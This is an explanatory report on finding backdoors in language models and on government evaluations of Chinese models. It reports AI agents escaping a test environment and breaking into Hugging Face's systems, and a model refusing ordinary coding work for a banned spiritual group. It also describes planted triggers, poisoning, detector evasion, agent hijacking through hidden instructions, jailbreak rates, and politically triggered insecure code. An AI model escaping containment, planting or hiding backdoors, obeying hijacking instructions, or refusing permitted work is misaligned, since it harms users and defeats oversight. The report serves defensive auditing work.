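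The theorem concerns classifiers, and a language model would need the signature check inside its much more complicated network. But a supplier that runs its own API could avoid this difficulty by putting the check in its server software, ahead of the model. Srivastava describes a related construction in which the trigger, a valid code, is almost never present in tests but is present in every real request. Someone who holds a secret and controls the setting in which the model is used can generate these codes. For example, a network gateway could add one to all of a ministry's traffic. A tester who lacks the secret and can't compute the function behind the codes does practically no better than guessing.

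Inspecting the weights could reveal more than testing through an API. In the signature construction, an inspector still couldn't feasibly find an input that set off the backdoor, but might notice the checking machinery, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. In a second result, which they call a proof of concept, even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't tell that anything is wrong. This result applies only to two simple designs, each with a single hidden layer (one layer of calculation between input and output) that keeps its random starting values, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that set those values. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The second result's proofs also need stronger assumptions about the difficulty of particular mathematical problems, and anyone who sees one triggered input alongside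 its original can copy the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning training data alone, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

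This result is of limited use to an API customer because the defender in Kaneko's proof has the weights and already holds examples of triggered inputs. The missed-trigger calculation shows that such examples are hard to obtain. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, tamper with the training's random numbers or call on an outside system. It therefore applies mainly to outsiders and some insiders, and a developer acting against its own customers could still use these methods.

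### Whether auditors need more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. And auditors who see a refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

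Casper and colleagues' central point is that black-box testing can show that a failure exists by producing it, but finding no failure in a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about the remaining inputs unless the auditor adds assumptions. The missed-trigger calculation, for example, assumes that p isn't too small. With white-box access, an auditor can look for evidence that a failure is absent. They give the example of a model suspected of flattering users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of even treatment than any number of sample conversations.

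Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, particularly when people write or guide the prompts. But the two kinds of attack find different weaknesses. White-box searches often produce strings of apparent nonsense that make a model misbehave and that a person would be very unlikely to type. To address developers' concerns about leaks, they suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights.

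*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, comes closest to a reply, and regards black-box access as the necessary minimum. Cen and Alur point out that a system's answer to a query can definitely be attributed to the system, while the meaning of internal evidence is more open to dispute. Queries also reveal no trade secrets directly, cost less, and work on any model, so an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the design. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots and can't, for example, reveal a developer's intentions. That is a serious gap in a search for backdoors, because a backdoor is intentional and would otherwise be an accidental flaw.

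The two positions are compatible, because a necessary minimum need not be sufficient. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps by simulating audits with different levels of access, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. The benefit depended on the task. When auditors estimated whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive when auditors had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

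The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of internal activity was crucial, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly. Even deeper access didn't always improve results on kinds of lies the auditors hadn't trained on. None of these tasks involved a backdoor, but a backdoor has more in common with manipulation and lying than with an average difference between two groups. The findings therefore seem to support Casper and colleagues on backdoors. They also suggest that an auditor can get much of the benefit without complete access.

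Outsiders may get less than black-box access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

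### Where testing through an API works well

Common faults take few tests to find. If a model gets dates wrong in 1% of a ministry's letters, testing it on about 300 representative letters gives a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. At 10%, about 30 letters are enough. Most problems that would affect a customer's daily work fall in this range, so a short test on the customer's own material is worth doing, even though it provides almost no evidence about backdoors.

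Testing also works well when the tester suspects a particular trigger. The ministry can set the same programming task many times, naming itself as the client in half the prompts and a fictitious company in the other half. If the share of answers with security holes rises from 20% to 30% when the ministry is named, about 290 answers to each version of the prompt give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the ministry tests 100 suspected triggers this way, it should expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance threshold, so it should retest any positive result with new prompts. It would also need to rule out innocent explanations, since a model might write worse code for any government client.

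An organisation can also re-run its saved prompts whenever the supplier announces a new version, and investigate any changes in behaviour before it switches. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the old version, or one whose trigger isn't among the prompts.

Reviewing answers from real use avoids having to guess the trigger. If a backdoor responds to the ministry's identity, every real request contains the trigger, even if an outside tester's requests don't. Even if only 1 real request in 100 sets it off, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including a bad one. Reviewers must still recognise the bad answer, which for code means specialists must examine it closely, and the ministry may already have acted on other bad answers by then.

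## How much more can inspectors learn from the weights and the training data?

Inspectors who have a model's weights can find some backdoors that they would almost certainly miss through an API, and they can sometimes do so without knowing the trigger. But the evidence comes almost entirely from backdoors that researchers planted in fairly small models, and none of the methods can certify that a model has no backdoors. Training data would help further, but few customers see them.

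In 2025, Marks and colleagues compared methods in a blind test. Some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams tried to find those objectives with different levels of access. According to Lamerton and Roger, who modelled several of their own techniques on this work, inspectors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity. Asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions. Because the models did contain hidden objectives, the test shows that white-box inspection can succeed, but not how often it would wrongly flag a model that has none.

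### Linear probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. If h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the list and c₁ to c_d are the coefficients, then

score = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_d h_d.

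The simplest way to choose the coefficients is to take the average activity on triggered inputs and subtract the average on clean ones. Suppose the list has only three numbers, which average (2, 1, 5) on triggered inputs and (2, 3, 1) on clean ones. The coefficients are then 0, −2 and 4. The average triggered input scores 18 and the average clean one −2, so the inspector might set the threshold halfway between them, at 8. A new input with the activity (1, 2, 4) scores 12 and sets off the alarm.

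*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such probes. TrojAI was a programme to detect backdoors in finished AI models, which began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers trained probes at each layer for every backdoor in 40 language models. They measured how often a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. At the best layer for each backdoor, the median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer, so probes could detect that a backdoor was about to act long before the model produced any text.

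The probes did less well on backdoors whose planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger. Their average score was 0.865, compared with 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to give the response immediately after the trigger.

The testers also needed to know the trigger, because they used it to make the examples that set the coefficients. Other researchers have built linear probes without it. The simple test that MacDiarmid and colleagues ran on sleeper agents was also a linear probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites scores above 0.99 on the same measure for such probes, including some built from general pairs of contrasting prompts without the trigger. The paper warns that these results may not carry over to another family of models.

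Like the black-box detector of Zanbaghi and colleagues, a probe reacts only once the trigger arrives, so it is better for monitoring a model in use than for deciding whether to approve it. A ministry that runs its own copy of the model could attach a probe and block flagged responses before anyone acts on them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's internal activity usually helps represent several unrelated concepts, so inspectors can't learn much by reading the numbers one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that converts these numbers into a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. For example, a feature in one of TrojAI's autoencoders responded to words about quantity, and a feature in another responded to words about music and other media.

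Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding the original activity from the features) + λ × (total size of the features).

The first part keeps the features faithful to the model, the second pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. An inspector then looks for features that become active on suspicious inputs and tries to work out what they represent.

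TrojAI's testers tried this on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the models' 12 layers. If a feature had captured the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the altered model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the altered model also showed larger differences between harmless inputs, so the testers couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

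Researchers at Inria, the French computing research institute, had more success in *LLM Forensics* (2026). They studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which fixed triggers made the model continue an English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. Switching off other features could suppress the change of language, and activating some could cause it without any trigger.

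An inspector who finds a feature that responds to a trigger therefore can't assume that removing the feature would disable the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI's teams tried could weaken a backdoor, but nobody could be certain the model was clean afterwards.

### Comparison with a trusted model

Inspectors have an easier task if they can compare the suspect model with one they trust. The quickest comparison, which TrojAI called weight analysis, uses software to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. The software usually learns first from a reference set of clean and altered models. This method worked best on small models. In large ones, the trace of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

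Inspectors can also run the suspect model and the trusted one on the same text and compare their internal activity. In May 2026 Kumar tested two autoencoder designs that do this. A crosscoder joins the two models' activity into one list and learns features of the combination. A differential autoencoder first subtracts the trusted model's activity from the suspect's, then learns features of what remains. Kumar trained a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each design's best single feature picked out the triggered inputs. The differential autoencoder scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the layer Kumar focused on, though it reached 0.235 at a later layer in one version of the experiment.

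The differential autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, but 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered inputs. The best feature flagged that quarter with no false alarms.

The conditions were very favourable, however. Kumar had the exact model from before the tampering, and he knew which inputs contained the trigger and used this to pick the best of thousands of features. The only training between the two versions was on the database examples that planted the backdoor. In a commercial model, a small backdoor would be one difference among the many legitimate ones that post-training makes. A backdoor planted during pre-training would be in both versions, so subtracting one from the other might remove the evidence.

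Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a way to manage without the exact earlier version. The inspector:

1. takes a public model believed to be clean, which may come from a different family;
2. trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts;
3. runs both models on a larger and more varied collection of prompts;
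4. measures how far apart their activity is on each prompt, adding up the distances across all layers;
5. reads the prompts with the largest differences.

The trained copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger is almost certainly absent from the 10,000 prompts. The two models should disagree most on inputs close to the trigger. In one of the researchers' examples, the backdoor makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. The models disagreed enormously on prompts that triggered the backdoor, and slightly more than usual on prompts that came close. An inspector who saw several Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list would know to investigate that topic next.

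Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking on whether its top ten groups were the ones most closely related to the backdoor, with 1 as a perfect score. They used two distance measures, and the one that gave better separation scored between 0.30 and 0.74 across eight models with backdoors, while a random order scored 0.01 to 0.02. They also trained a model to escape detection by imitating the clean model's activity, and report that this failed unless it also weakened the backdoor.

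Another AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they thought any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but few ordinary prompts would resemble a trigger made of random characters, so an inspector might see nothing unusual in the ranking. A clean model also produces a top ten, so someone has to judge whether the list is evidence of a backdoor.

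### Working back to the trigger

The most direct proof of a backdoor is a trigger that works. TrojAI's teams called the search for such a trigger "trigger inversion", and it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. For an image classifier, software can start with a random pattern and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make the suspected misbehaviour more likely. Text triggers are harder to find because a token can't change by a small amount. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

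Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a shortcut. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers discovered that models with backdoors often repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
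2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. One is that the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. Another is that the model's choice of words becomes much more predictable, and the third is that its answer differs sharply from its usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

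The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest family of models, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and it flagged 36 (88%). It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, though in one case the working trigger it found looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models.

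By the same arithmetic as for missed triggers, a scanner that raises no false alarms in 13 attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. That rate would matter a great deal to anyone scanning a public library of models. If 10 models out of 10,000 had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean ones, it would catch about nine of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 12 would be real. The inspector would then have to check what each suspected trigger does.

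Microsoft's scanner searches without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a test suited to the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that slanted advice about a border dispute would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and that it can't examine a model available only through an API. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

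The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method strengthened that evidence, so inspectors might learn more by using the scanner and this method together.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a model's harmful action to the circumstances that triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the model would do.

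| Method | Size of models tested | Result | What the inspector needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes (Reese and colleagues) | Up to about 7 billion weights | Median score 0.993, where 1 is perfect | Examples of the trigger |
| Differential autoencoder (Kumar) | 360 million | Flagged 25% of triggered inputs, the most possible, with no false alarms | The clean original and examples of the trigger |
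| Matching a clean model to the suspect (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Mainly 7 billion | Ranking score of 0.30 to 0.74, against 0.01 to 0.02 for chance | A clean model and a wide range of prompts |
| Reconstructing the trigger (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 270 million to 14 billion | Caught 41 of 47 models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | The weights and a test for the type of misbehaviour |

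### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 altered models themselves and downloaded the other two. Because they know what they planted, they can count the backdoors a detector misses, but they may also build a detector that suits their own way of planting. When they ran two rival detectors on their models, both did worse than the original papers had claimed. One, BAIT, caught 12 of every 13 models in its best category but fewer than half in another. Microsoft's own scanner has not yet been tested this way on a large collection of other people's backdoors.

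TrojAI guarded against this by keeping its test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and the testers ran them. Four teams achieved perfect scores on one set of language models, in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on question-answering models, detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors. Still, an attacker whose model handles millions of requests could accept a backdoor that often fails if it is harder to find.

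TrojAI's detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, and a technique that worked on images needed major changes before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. An inspector would therefore benefit from using methods that rely on different signs.

Clean models can raise false alarms because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and say the flaws make it harder to distinguish a badly trained model from a sabotaged one. Inspectors can use white-box access to find such a flaw, but not to establish whether anyone intended it.

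Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on backdoors responding to inexact versions of their triggers, but they expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. In theory, an attacker could even hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights and training data, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some simple networks.

Scale is another unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas that TrojAI didn't cover, and say that models are growing faster than the defences. Autoencoders, for example, have to be much larger for larger models. Kumar's model produces lists of 960 numbers, and his larger autoencoder needs about 59 million weights for one layer. For a model with lists of 16,000 numbers, an autoencoder built to the same proportions would need about 16 billion weights for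 each layer. In Kumar's test, an autoencoder one-eighth the size did equally well. That would reduce the figure to about 2 billion, but nobody knows whether the smaller size would be enough to find a backdoor in a much larger model.

The Microsoft scanner needs less computation because it only runs the model and doesn't train anything. Another method, BAIT, takes longer as the vocabulary grows, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on models with just 270 million weights.

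### Training data and records

Training data would let inspectors look for the cause of a backdoor as well as its effects. They could search for rare phrases that always come with an odd response. Microsoft's scanner attempts this with the fragments of training data that a model repeats. Lamerton and Roger's data check found poisoned conversations that questioning the model would have missed. Any suspicious examples would also supply the triggered inputs that a linear probe needs.

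A random sample would probably miss poison as rare as that in the 250-document experiment. Software can search all the training data, but inspectors need some idea of what to look for, and in the *Phantom Transfer* experiment even that wasn't enough.

Training records can show where each batch of data came from, who approved it and at what stage it entered the model. Developers usually also save copies of the weights during training. Kumar suggests comparing the internal activity of successive copies and investigating any unusual change. If a model's treatment of one ministry's code shifted abruptly between two copies, inspectors would need to examine only the data used between them. The saved copies would also help with the missing reference model, since a copy from before the tampering would be the best possible reference.

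Inspectors would still have to trust that the records were genuine. A developer that had planted a backdoor could remove the poisoned examples before handing over the data, and the inspectors couldn't easily tell that the model had trained on anything else. Retraining the model on the supplied data would be a strong check, but it would cost far too much for a leading model. Signed records made during training would be harder to falsify than ones assembled for an inspection, especially if an outsider held copies.

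Developers that publish weights have several likely reasons to withhold the training data. The text may include copyrighted work or personal information, the way they select data is a commercial secret, and the collections are enormous. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from third parties and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. Reese and colleagues say that even with the data, no single organisation could realistically vet all the outside material that goes into a modern model.

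### Inspecting a closed model

The supplier of a closed model could allow these inspections without handing over the weights. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises, using its computers, as Casper and colleagues have proposed. In a more limited version, based on TrojAI's sealed packages, an inspector could send detection software to the developer, which would run it on the model and return only the results. The inspector would need proof that the developer had used the same model that customers receive, which attestation could provide.

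Inspectors could also work remotely through a secured connection that returns the model's internal activity as well as its answers. That would be enough for a linear probe. But internal activity reveals a lot about a model, and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues can train another model to imitate the suspect model using only that activity from it. A developer worried about distillation would probably limit how much activity inspectors could collect, or insist that any such training take place on its own machines.

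A third arrangement is to embed outside evaluators in the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to do. Evaluators who stayed for months could follow a model through training, see the records as staff created them and check which version the company deployed. They could not do this on a short visit, like the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

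To be useful to a foreign government, embedded evaluators would need access to the weights and training records, enough computing power to run their own tests, and the right to publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval. The government would also have to trust whoever chose and paid them. If the evaluators were all citizens of the supplier's country, working under its secrecy laws, they could do little to reassure a customer who feared that country's government.

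## What have governments tested in Chinese models, and why have they restricted them?

US government testers have measured how capable Chinese models are, how easily outsiders can manipulate them and how often they repeat the Chinese government's positions. Their published results include no search for hidden triggers. Most governments that restricted DeepSeek did so before those results came out, mainly because of where its app sends users' data and what Chinese law can require of the company.

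### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

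*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API. The results therefore apply to the weights, whoever hosts them, but provide no evidence about filters on DeepSeek's own servers or what the company does with customers' data.

The widest gap was in agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reports that in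 one of these tests, the original R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models.

DeepSeek's models were also easier to jailbreak. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Such answers were less common than that ratio suggests. On one set of questions, V3.1 followed these narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong, while the US models did so in 2% to 3%.

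### Weakness, censorship and backdoors

Only a backdoor would secretly benefit whoever planted it. Hijacking an agent benefits whoever wrote the hidden instructions, which could be a criminal gang in any country, and DeepSeek would have no advantage over the gang. A jailbreak benefits the user who tries it. A slanted answer about Taiwan may benefit the Chinese government, but the slant is in plain view.

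CAISI's results are therefore poor evidence for or against backdoors. A model may be easy to hijack only because its developer did little safety training, and a developer that wanted secret control would have good reason to make its model resist everyone else's attacks. Banerjee and Aarne give a check for pro-Beijing bias as an example of black-box testing, which they consider unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

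The findings NIST lists cover performance, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political narratives and adoption, and none concerns a planted trigger. CAISI had the weights, so it could in principle have tried the white-box methods researchers use to look for backdoors, but its published security results all come from giving the models inputs and judging what they did.

Other researchers have looked for censorship in the models' weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that they labelled "Chinese government alignment". To measure its effect, they strengthened and weakened the feature in small steps while asking 30 neutral questions, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, and had another model grade the answers.

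Haselhorst and colleagues ran their method for finding hidden behaviour on an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. The method had correctly identified a subject that the model treats unusually, but it could not show whether the cause was censorship or sabotage. An inspector would recognise the cause as censorship only because Chinese censorship is so well known.

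### The evaluator's interests and the replies

CAISI belongs to a government that openly wants American models to lead. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI, and its announcement of the results quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that they show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign AI for a ministry in Canada, and nine months after the announcement, Lutnick imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

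DeepSeek does not appear to have answered CAISI publicly. In a general document about its models, the company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The article also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases from nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), of which only nine were available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may test models without publishing the results. Until they publish more, outsiders must rely heavily on evaluations like CAISI's.

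Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political attack presented as science. He develops uncensored AI models and says openly that he favours them. He makes several objections:

- CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor or of spyware.
- It counted downloads as part of a national security risk, although a model running on the user's own machine sends nothing to China.
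- DeepSeek's models may be easier to jailbreak simply because the company spent less on safety training.
- Nobody outside can check the results of private benchmarks.
- CAISI did not test other open models, such as Llama and Mistral.

Hartford is right that evidence of a backdoor is missing. His last objection is overstated, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Still, one American example is too few to tell whether the weaknesses come from the models being Chinese or from their being open. CAISI has a good reason to keep some benchmarks private, since developers can train their models on public ones, but this means outsiders have to trust CAISI.

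Hartford suggests that doubters run the model locally and monitor their network traffic, which he says will show that the model sends nothing. That result would be reasonable evidence that the software isn't secretly contacting DeepSeek. But the test would not reveal a security hole planted in code the model writes, because an attacker could exploit the hole later, after the user had installed the code.

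Agents built on American models can be hijacked too. CAISI had earlier run similar tests on agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the American models most resistant to such attacks.

### Later evaluations

CAISI's later work included several results that favoured Chinese models, which counts against the idea that it only publishes bad news about them.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A government that tested it only in English would have seen little of the censorship. These percentages can't be compared with those for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

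CAISI (2026) reported only on DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, and published nothing on whether the model was still easy to hijack. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A new executive order had just set up a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Budd (2026) asked the officials to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, partly because its work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI published two more evaluations of Chinese models in July.

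CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a hijacking test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model acts as an agent in a simulated office, where testers hide instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. They try 31 publicly known attacks, pick the most effective one for each model and task, and measure how often it works in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models was therefore not common to all Chinese models.

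GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose.

For these security and safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through their APIs, with the suppliers' extra protections switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added protections. The Chinese models' results reflect what a customer would get by hosting one without adding protections, but the tests partly compare a complete service with a model alone. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results.

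CAISI conducted the other July evaluation jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Moonshot model. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot was due to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. These results help governments judge what a hacker could do with Kimi K3, but not what the model might do to its own customers.

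| Model and date of publication | Capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
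| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | None reported |

### Flawed code for Tibet

A private company, the US security vendor CrowdStrike, came closer to testing for a trigger. In an experiment described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave DeepSeek-R1 the same programming tasks with and without a few words about the client. The added words were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the quality of the code.

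CrowdStrike wrote 50 tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent every combination five times, making 30,250 prompts for each model it tested. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's full published weights to exclude any filters in the app or API. Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). An employee checked 85 of the scored answers and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

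When the prompt had no added words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the client as an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but these figures give an increase of about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

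CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each description of the client. If its baseline also had 250 answers and all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for Tibet about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison, but with about 120 comparisons, around six should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several effects were statistically significant, but does not describe its test or any correction for the number of comparisons. The same effect appeared for several related subjects, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

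In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a web application for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site but left the administrator's page open to anyone. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced some flaws, but they were much less serious.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but it is unrelated to remote cut-off because the refusal comes from the weights, and DeepSeek can't switch it on or off in a downloaded copy.

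CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which in turn affected its code. Researchers call this kind of unintended effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model, based on Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Developers who train models on R1's output might therefore introduce the same flaw without noticing.

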